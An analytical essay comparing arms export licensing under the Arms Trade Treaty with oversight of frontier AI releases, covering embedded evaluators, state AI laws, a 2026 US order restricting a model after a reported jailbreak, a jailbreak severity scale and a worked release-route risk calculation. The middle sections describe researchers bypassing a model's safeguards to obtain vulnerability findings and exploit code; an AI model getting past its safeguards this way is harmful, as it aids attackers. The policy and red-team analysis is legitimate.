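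It is hard to measure whether the ATT has changed what its members export. Comparing members with non-members at a single point in time would be misleading, because many members already had strict controls before joining. A better design would follow both groups over time. If members' sales to abusive governments fell from 100 to 80 after they joined, while non-members' sales fell from 100 to 90, the treaty might explain 10 points of the 20-point fall, but only if both groups' sales would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The war in Ukraine makes that assumption doubtful, since exports from Russia, a non-member, collapsed for other reasons.

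The effect on EU members is probably small, because they had applied the "clear risk" standard for years before the treaty existed.

Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *The organized hypocrisy of ethical foreign policy*, analysed arms exports by leading Western suppliers between 1992 and 2004, when these governments increasingly claimed to take human rights into account. They found little sign that the suppliers avoided exporting to governments with poor human rights records. The study predates the ATT, so it does not measure the treaty's effect, but it is a reason not to assume that suppliers restrain their exports just because they have criteria.

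Anna Stavrianakis, a British scholar of the arms trade, thinks risk assessment can make matters worse. In *Requiem for Risk* (2020), she used Britain's arms sales to the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen to argue that the procedure does more to legitimise exports than to restrain them. Officials can say they have examined the risk rigorously, yet they know too little about particular attacks to conclude that the risk is clear.

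The aftermath of the F-35 case fits her argument rather well, because the unsuccessful challenge gave the government a new reason to praise its own system. A government spokesperson told Johnson that the High Court had upheld the government's "thorough and lawful decision making", and that Britain had one of the most robust export control regimes in the world. But the judges had assessed the process only for rationality and had not ruled on whether the exemption complied with the treaties.

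Some critics would prefer a rule that requires less assessment. A commentary in The Political Quarterly called for a two-way arms embargo on Israel, covering purchases as well as sales. An embargo is harder to evade through a convenient risk estimate, but it is less precise. The licences that ministers left in place in 2024 covered parts for training aircraft that cannot carry live weapons and parts for air defence systems, which protect civilians from rockets. Whether to stop these exports depends partly on whether the aim is to prevent particular violations or to put pressure on a government.

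Defenders of criteria can point to their consequences. Britain suspended about 30 licences, which would have been harder to demand without a published standard. The Dutch ban began with a lawsuit based on the "clear risk" test, and a British court used the same test in 2019 to send decisions on Saudi Arabia back to ministers. Litigation also revealed that officials had been able to judge very few incidents in Gaza. Campaigners have much weaker grounds for challenging a sale under the American order of 2026, which contains no human rights standard that a sale could fail.

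Stavrianakis's argument is strongest where the government that wants the sale can also suspend the rule. The Dutch and British governments had similar criteria and similar reasons for protecting the F-35, but only the Dutch government had to apply its criteria once it reconsidered the exports.

### Who can overrule an AI developer?

A company that releases a frontier model has a more direct financial interest in the decision than most ministers who license arms exports. It also writes the safety framework, estimates the risk and decides whether its safeguards are enough. Outside review has grown quickly in late 2026, but most of it gives outsiders a view of the decision without the power to change it.

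On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

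OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication.

These arrangements address a weakness that the arms cases exposed. Al-Haq could not see the secret evidence and had to rely on special advocates, lawyers who could see it, to argue about it. The Dutch parliament never received the reassessment. An assessor inside the company can compare the published account of a model with the internal one. But METR, unlike a bank examiner, has no authority behind it that can order the company to change course.

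The right to ask an assessor to delay its report could matter a good deal. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after warning that the model might have reached the company's highest threshold. If an assessor had objected but agreed to hold its report back for a month, the public would have read the objection only after the release. For open weights, that would be too late to prevent anything. An agreement could avoid this by letting the assessor publish at least a one-sentence objection before any release.

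Three American states have added legal duties for AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, 2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

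| Form of review | What it adds | Could it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Wide internal access; reports the company cannot veto | No, though a critical report might persuade the company |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Access within an agreed scope; independent reports that OpenAI can ask to delay | No, and a delayed report might appear after the release |
| California's SB 53 | Published framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Not directly |
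| New York's RAISE Act | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours, fines | Not directly |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent audits every year from 2028 | Not directly; an audit may come after the release |

None of the three laws requires a developer to apply for permission before releasing a model. Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, and an annual audit is too infrequent for a company that releases several frontier models a year. Still, auditors could find that a company repeatedly failed to run the tests it had promised, which would make its next safety claim harder to believe.

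A duty to publish a framework constrains developers more if someone can enforce the framework itself. California's attorney general can seek civil penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework. A company that had promised never to release a model above a certain level of risk would therefore risk penalties as well as embarrassment if it released one. It could still rewrite the promise first, much as the British minister departed from his criteria, and the law would only require it to publish the new version with a justification.

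The fines alone are unlikely to deter a large company. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the law covers. If a month's delay would cost a developer $50 million in sales, the developer could release without the delay, pay the maximum fine and still be $49 million better off. Damage to its reputation, or a customer's refusal to buy, might cost it more than the fine.

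An employee may sometimes have more influence than any of these outsiders. Edward Bell, the British licensing chief who advised suspending sales to Saudi Arabia in 2016, could not overrule his minister, but his written advice later helped show the public how doubtful the decision had been. California's whistleblower protection makes a similar record more likely to emerge from an AI company. But stopping a release against the company's wishes requires legal power over the release itself. The federal government used such power in June 2026, when it restricted who could use Mythos 5.

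## When governments put AI models under export licensing

The US government first tried to license exports of AI models in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), dealt mainly with chips but also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. A developer would generally have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

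The rule exempted open weights, so a developer might have needed a licence to send weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for everyone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that American dual-use law does not cover software that is already widely available. The figure of 10²⁶ operations was also a rough guide to danger, because developers get more ability out of the same number of operations as training methods improve, though it is easy to state and fairly easy to check.

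The control was never used. On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would repeal it later, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The formal repeal took another 18 months. When the government wanted to restrict a model in June 2026, it had no working rule written for AI models and had to use general powers.

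### From voluntary review to compulsory licence

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. It directed federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could submit frontier models up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners" (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). Officials would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the scheme covered. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, notes that Trump had dropped an earlier plan for a 90-day review after industry leaders objected. Under its terms, the order cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing.

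Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners in Project Glasswing. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, called administration officials to report that its researchers had got past the model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called, and that officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down.

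That afternoon Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

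Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when the government lifted the remaining controls, and public access returned on 1 July.

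Mythos 5 thus came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. This order makes sense to an arms licensing official, because the danger depends on who uses a model as well as on the model itself. The government knew who would use Mythos 5 and could remove anyone from the list at any time. It could not vet the general public, so for Fable 5 it had to rely on the safeguards, which were in dispute.

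### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A section of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS can do this by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that BIS had sent such letters to Nvidia about chips bound for China.

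No earlier export control had covered access to a running AI model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers don't think BIS already has it.

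The controls on foreigners inside the United States depended on the idea of a "deemed export". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. An engineer who handles Fable 5's weights probably receives the technology, but a customer who types a question receives only an answer. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

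The government could argue that access to a model gradually transfers the technology, because foreign developers can distil a model from its answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing. But Harvard Law Review draws a close parallel with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from one to something like its source code.

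*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers a narrower theory. American law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might fit that definition if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. This theory would avoid the problem of release, since the user clearly receives the answer. But it would support a control on dangerous answers, whereas Lutnick had restricted the whole model. To justify a blanket ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

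The military intelligence provision was also a poor basis for such a broad order. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the provision concerns named countries, and the order applied equally to civilians in other countries, such as Denmark.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with software developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It called its loss "immediate, irreparable and existential" (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). Legion argued that no statute authorised the order, and that Congress must clearly authorise the executive to decide a question of such importance. It also invoked a law that protects the free flow of "informational materials" from emergency sanctions. The government lifted the controls a week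 later, and there seems to have been no ruling since. The government's legal theory is therefore untested, and a future commerce secretary could try it again.

### What the evidence showed

With the safeguards bypassed, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when the company gave them the same work. All of the models tested, of which there were at least eight, could write the demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5.

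Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its product back. Its account also expanded over time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, described a few minor, already known vulnerabilities and did not mention the exploit code. One outsider, Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, supported the company. She read the Amazon report when Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

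If Anthropic's comparison is right, the marginal risk of what Amazon obtained was close to zero, because an attacker could have got the same from another model without any bypass. The bypass could still have been dangerous if it also worked for more harmful requests. Anthropic describes the model behind Fable 5's safeguards as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled humans, so officials had good reason to ask how much more of that ability the same method could unlock.

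Anthropic replied that the method exposed none of it. The company says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. CAISI's view carries more weight than Anthropic's, but Anthropic is the one reporting it, and it came after the shutdown.

### The settlement

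Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The price is that Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during routine programming, and passes the blocked ones to an older model. Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- early access to models that push forward abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a wide release
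- prompt warning of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work with other developers on a shared, voluntary security standard

Fortune (2026) interpreted the commitments partly as a way to avoid another delayed release, but they are promises by the company, not conditions of a licence. An arms exporter who breaks a licence condition knows which permission is at stake and what the penalties are. Anthropic has only Lutnick's warning, in his letter of 26 June, that he might change the controls again if circumstances changed. Lutnick's public statement that the two sides had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5" still suggested that he saw the outcome as a permission (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

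### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a finding on four axes.

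| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The output greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The method works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skill and many attempts to get a working attack | It works on the first or second try |
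| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Reviewers add up the scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and classify the finding as informational, no matter how broad or well known the method is. Based on Anthropic's test results, the Amazon finding would presumably be informational.

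The capability gain depends on what other tools can do on the day of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have scored high, but one that finds it today scores zero because every scanner detects it. Measuring the gain this way is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it has a weakness as a standard for governments because the baseline moves with each rival release.

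The scale also leaves out who the attackers are and how many there will be, and it does not tie any level to a government action. Anthropic promises to begin temporary fixes at once for the most severe class, but officials and developers have not agreed on what finding would justify withdrawing a model from its users.

### Two accounts of the same day

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made the government's fullest public case. He said that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused and put its consumer product ahead of safety, so the government reluctantly used export controls as a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had paused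 access while it dealt with the report.

Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, nobody could release a new frontier model. But it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases under a process set out in law.

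The accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic looked at what the bypass had produced, while officials looked at what it might produce. Both could have been right on the Friday afternoon, when nobody had yet tested the method's limits. In *The Anthropic episode*, the French law professor Théodore Christakis takes roughly this middle view, describing the order as either a response to a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response, but not as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe.

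Others suspected the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year after it sought limits on military use of its models, and the defence secretary publicly welcomed the new controls. The R Street Institute objected that the government had not restricted GPT-5.5, which could produce the same results. An official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. That is a fair reply if the government was worried about the capabilities the safeguards were meant to block, but not if it was worried about what Amazon had obtained.

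### The argument that a capability cannot be recalled

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two approaches to control. Under an incremental-risk approach, which is the same as the marginal-risk test, the government restricts a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do. Under a capability-based approach, a dangerous ability is enough to justify restriction, even if other models on the market already have it. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the capability-based approach too quickly. Governments cannot reverse the spread of an ability, so officials who wait for proof that a model offers something new may act too late.

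The argument is strongest for open weights, where a single download is permanent. It is weaker for a model on Anthropic's own computers, because access can be withdrawn. On 12 June, a capability that hundreds of millions of people could use in the afternoon was gone by night. Attackers would still have had any vulnerabilities they had already found, code they had saved and models they had trained on Fable 5's answers, which are reasons to act quickly when a bypass is serious. But Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, a record of use that an arms exporter does not have, so it could search past requests for signs that anyone had used the bypass.

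Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) go further and argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and that the United States should focus on domestic regulation instead. Their conclusion is probably too strong for the short term, since a few months' delay may be worth having if defenders use it to repair software. Their argument is much stronger against controls with no end date, because by the end of the year open-weight models may offer what the government withheld in June.

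### The June order judged by Article 7

Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty is a useful standard for comparison, although the treaty does not bind the United States or cover software. Since Fable 5 was already on sale, the order was closer to revoking a licence than to refusing one. The treaty encourages states to reassess exports they have already authorised, so it was proper for the government to reopen the question after Amazon's call.

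The order's criteria were unclear. Article 7 names the harms that count and requires an objective and non-discriminatory assessment. Lutnick did not name a harm or a level of risk, or say which military intelligence uses he was concerned about. The bar the official described to Axios resembles a developer's capability threshold, but the government had not published it, so other companies could not tell whether their next models would cross it.

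The government had a report from a credible source with technical skill, which is better evidence than British officials often had about air strikes in Yemen. But it apparently acted before anyone independent had checked how far the method went, even though it had the means to check. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts more than 40 evaluations by CAISI, which already had testing agreements with the leading developers.

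The public also cannot tell which of two risks the government was acting on. Hoefer mentions a report that officials were worried because a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The report comes from a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. If the report is true, it would fit the military intelligence provision much better than the Amazon finding does.

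Officials looked for mitigation by asking Anthropic for a fix or a withdrawal. If Sacks is right that the company refused, Anthropic is partly to blame. But 90 minutes was too short to build a fix. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had a filter that satisfied the government, so mitigation was available. The order may have slowed that work by barring foreign employees from the model they might have been repairing.

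Article 7 requires little explanation from an exporting state, which must give the importing state appropriate information about an authorisation on request, subject to national law. EU rules are stricter and require member states to explain refusals to one another. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that allied governments using the models for defence got no warning in June and had no contractual remedy. Some secrecy was justified because publishing the bypass would have helped attackers, but Lutnick could still have told Anthropic in confidence what he feared.

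Whether a shutdown is proportionate depends on how long it lasts as well as on its scope. Suppose that on 12 June officials saw a one-in-five chance that the bypass opened up the model's full hacking ability, which would do 100 units of expected harm a day, and that a shutdown would do 10 units of harm a day. Leaving the model up would have done 20 units of expected harm a day, so they would have been right to stop it. If a few days' testing then cut the chance to one in fifty, the expected harm of leaving the model up would fall to 2 units a day, and the shutdown would become the more harmful choice. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a brief emergency stop is much easier to defend than 18 days under an order that ran "until further notice".

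The order's scope was harder to justify. A bypass works equally well for an American criminal and a foreign one, and Anthropic already blocked users in hostile countries. The order would not have stopped an American from passing answers to somebody abroad. Its legal effect was mainly on allies and foreign workers, though in practice it affected everyone. It also gave foreign customers a reason to buy elsewhere. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls encourage buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives, even inferior ones.

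Rasser proposes four levels of response. A narrow jailbreak would lead to a repair and closer monitoring. Moderate help to attackers would lead to narrower access and better logs, and a dangerous ability behind weak safeguards would justify a temporary restriction. Only an acute threat would trigger an emergency order. An independent agency would check the claim within 72 hours and publish a written finding within 30 days, and a restriction would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. These levels alone would not have settled the argument in June, since Anthropic would have put the Amazon finding at the lowest level and Sacks would have put it near the highest, but someone would have had to decide between them on the evidence.

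### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's partial approval, it released the model to a small group of partners. It said that it had limited the release at the government's request and had told the government who was taking part. The administration cleared the wider release on 8 July, Axios reported. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this amounted to government approval of a release that legally needed none.

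That description seems fair, because the government reviewed the item, agreed to a list of end users and later widened it, much as a licensing office would. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just seen the action against its competitor Anthropic. The gentler method had advantages, because nobody lost a tool they were already using and the delay was 12 days. But it left even less of a record than the action against Anthropic, since a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court.

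The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Keeping the test questions secret can be justified, since developers could train their models to pass them and some may reveal unfixed flaws, but those reasons do not apply to the rules about what follows from a result. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the American scheme with the EU AI Act, which sets out in public law when officials may demand information about a model and evaluate it. Campaigners could take the British government to court over Yemen because its arms export criteria were public, but outsiders cannot show that an American official has departed from a framework that only the government and the developers have seen.

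### Controls on chips, and China's draft

In November 2026 BIS addressed remote access again, this time by controlling the advanced chips in data centres. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that BIS extended licence requirements for chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of diversion risks. The same rule formally repealed the 2025 control on model weights.

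The chip rule is easier to defend than the June order was. It depends on the shipment of a physical item and on what the exporter knows about its use, so BIS does not have to call each remote session an export. It also has a published threshold and applies to every supplier. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing chip controls by renting computers in third countries. The rule is already in force, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027. It controls the hardware used to build and run powerful models but does not restrict who may use a finished one.

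On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs, the kind of access Lutnick had restricted. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so the weights that Moonshot and other Chinese developers have published would remain free to download.

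The draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a developer might still need permission before publishing a listed technology for the first time, including as a new open-weight release. If the final text keeps that requirement, China would license the one kind of release that the American rule of 2025 did not restrict.

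## One model, three release routes: a worked assessment

When US officials restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they published no estimate of the additional harm they expected it to cause. A hypothetical example, with all numbers invented, shows how a developer could make such an estimate and how much its decision then depends on the rule it applies.

A company has finished a model that is very good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. It must decide how to release the model for the next 12 months: through vetted access, through an API or as open weights.

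### The inputs

The company expects 2 malicious users to get into a vetted programme, 200 to try to misuse an API, and 400 to try to misuse open weights. Half of the malicious users in the vetted programme get past the safeguards, because approved users work with a less restricted version. The API's safeguards stop 98% of those who try to misuse it. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, so all 400 get past them.

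Each malicious user who gets that far has a 1% chance of causing a serious incident, such as shutting down a hospital group's computers. Each incident costs $100 million. With open weights, the expected number of incidents per year is 400 × 1 × 0.01 = 4.

A rival will publish a comparable open-weight model after six months, and from then on attackers could do the same damage without the company's model. If incidents occur evenly through the year, the release adds only half of them.

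| | Vetted access | API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious users who try | 2 | 200 | 400 |
| Share who get past safeguards | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Chance that each then causes a serious incident | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected incidents | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4 |
| Expected added incidents | 0.005 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Expected added harm | $0.5 million | $2 million | $200 million |
| Benefit | $30 million | $300 million | $350 million |
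| Benefit minus harm | $29.5 million | $298 million | $150 million |

The benefits counted here are to society, such as repaired software and programmers' time saved, not the company's revenue. Open weights bring $50 million more in benefits than the API because some users can't send confidential data to an outside company and some researchers need the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests that such benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk the decision-maker will tolerate. The invented model is capable enough to be dangerous, so the company has to calculate whether the benefits outweigh the added risk.

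### How the inputs compare with published figures

The method is standard. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates risk from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use much the same formula, then multiply the result by a factor for the release route.

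Six months is a realistic delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 finding that open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar lag in July, but in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* it warned that the lag does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. The institute also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, the testers repeated their requests.

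The $100 million cost per incident falls within the range that Anterola and colleagues assume. In their estimates, a successful attack costs $50 million if it uses unknown flaws to breach a well-defended organisation and $500 million if it spreads through a software supplier. But nearly three quarters of the added harm in their main estimate comes from more common crimes such as phishing, which the invented example leaves out. Anterola and colleagues do not count any benefit to defenders, so their totals are not enough to decide whether a release is worthwhile.

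### What each rule decides

If the company balances each route alone, it approves all three, because the benefit exceeds the expected harm every time.

The answer changes if the company sets a threshold and refuses any route with at least a 10% chance of one or more added incidents. If incidents are independent and the expected number is *n*, that chance is about 1 − *e*<sup>−*n*</sup>. The chance is 0.5% for vetted access, 2% for the API and 86% for open weights, so the company refuses only open weights.

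The mitigation reading uses the earlier illustrative rule that safeguards must at least halve the risk. The company again refuses open weights, since nothing stops the 400 users. The API passes easily. Vetted access adds the least harm but only just passes, because half of its malicious users get past the safeguards. The identity check keeps nearly everyone else out, but that counts under the rule only if the company treats the check as a safeguard too.

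| Rule | Vetted access | API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance each route alone | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Refuse at a 10% chance of an added incident | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Refuse unless safeguards halve the risk | Approve, barely | Approve | Refuse |
| Compare the routes | Worse than the API | Choose | Refuse |

### Comparing the routes with one another

Officials judge each export licence application on its own. The official with the application for 200 armoured vehicles can approve it, attach conditions or refuse it, but can't decide to sell the vehicles to a ministry with a better record elsewhere. In balancing, the official therefore compares the export with no export.

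A developer can release the same model in several ways, so it should ask how much benefit and harm each wider route adds to the one before. Moving from vetted access to an API adds $270 million of benefit and $1.5 million of harm, so it is clearly worthwhile. Moving from the API to open weights adds $50 million of benefit and $198 million of harm, so the developer should stop at the API. Open weights looked acceptable when assessed alone only because that assessment counted their full $350 million benefit, $300 million of which the API provides with 1% of the harm.

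Some developers of open models already reason this way. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that the question is often which release channel to use, not whether to release. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, produced the framework jointly. It sorts models into a green zone for full open release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release and a red zone in which the developer suspends release. The invented model would probably be yellow, but the framework gives no figures for the boundaries between zones.

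Article 7 of the ATT requires states to consider mitigating measures, so it could accommodate the comparison. Keeping the weights private is one such measure, and it removes 99% of the added harm and a seventh of the benefit. A developer that left it out of the assessment would be like an official who approved the armoured vehicles without asking whether inspections were possible.

### If the rival arrives sooner

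Suppose the rival publishes its model after one month instead of six. The company's open weights would then add a twelfth of the four incidents, or 0.33, and the API would add 0.0033. Moving from the API to open weights adds about $33 million of harm and, as before, $50 million of benefit, so a company that compares routes now approves open weights. A company with the 10% threshold still refuses, because the chance of at least one added incident is 28%.

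With the other inputs unchanged, the comparison favours open weights if the rival arrives within about a month and a half, but the threshold allows them only if the rival arrives within about ten days.

But the new comparison overstates the case for open weights, because it reduces the harm to account for the rival's model but not the benefit. A hospital that needs a model on its own computers could download the rival's model too. If the $50 million represents six months of benefits that nobody else could supply, one month is worth about $8 million. That is far less than $33 million, so the company should still refuse. An early rival strengthens the case for open weights only if the company's model offers legitimate users something that the rival's doesn't, such as better support for their language or a licence they can accept.

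### A small chance of a very large loss

The calculation so far gives every incident the same cost. Suppose that open release also adds a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion loss, perhaps from an attack that disables power and payments across a large country for weeks. The expected cost of that risk is 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million. Even with the rival one month away and the benefit held at $50 million, moving to open weights adds about $133 million of expected harm, so a company comparing routes again refuses to make that move.

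| Case | Extra harm of open weights over the API | Comparison, with $50 million of extra benefit | Chance of an added incident | 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival after six months | $198 million | Refuse | 86% | Refuse |
| Rival after one month | $33 million | Approve | 28% | Refuse |
| Rival after one month, with the possible $100 billion loss | $133 million | Refuse | 28% | Refuse |

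The 10% threshold correctly rules out the release in the last row, but not because of the catastrophe, which adds only 0.1% to the 28% risk. If the catastrophe were the only danger, the release would easily pass. A company using thresholds needs a much lower one for catastrophes.

Arms control campaigners have a way of including such losses. Under Control Arms' *Arms Trade Treaty Articles 6 & 7 Flowchart and Indicator Checklist* (2026), officials rate the likelihood of each harm after mitigation as low, medium or high, then combine that rating with the harm's impact. A risk can be overriding because the harm is likely, or because it would be very serious even though it is less likely. Officials refuse the transfer if the overall risk is high. A medium risk calls for more mitigation and is probably overriding too.

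Three levels are easy to use, but they are too coarse for the invented case. When the rival is one month away, open weights become the worse choice once the chance of the $100 billion loss exceeds about one in 6,000. Chances of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 would surely both count as "low", yet they lead to opposite decisions, and no test of the model could distinguish between them. The company has to admit that it is judging how much catastrophic risk it may impose on other people.

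### API first, weights later

A fourth option is to offer the API now and publish the weights when the rival's model arrives. In the original case, the API adds $2 million of harm during the first six months. After that, on the example's assumptions, open weights add no incidents because attackers already have the rival's model. If benefits accrue evenly over time and users still value the company's weights after the rival's release, the total benefit is half of $300 million plus half of $350 million, or $325 million. The net benefit is then $323 million, higher than for any of the three original routes.

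Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in roughly this order. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners evaluated the model first, wider access and the API followed, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

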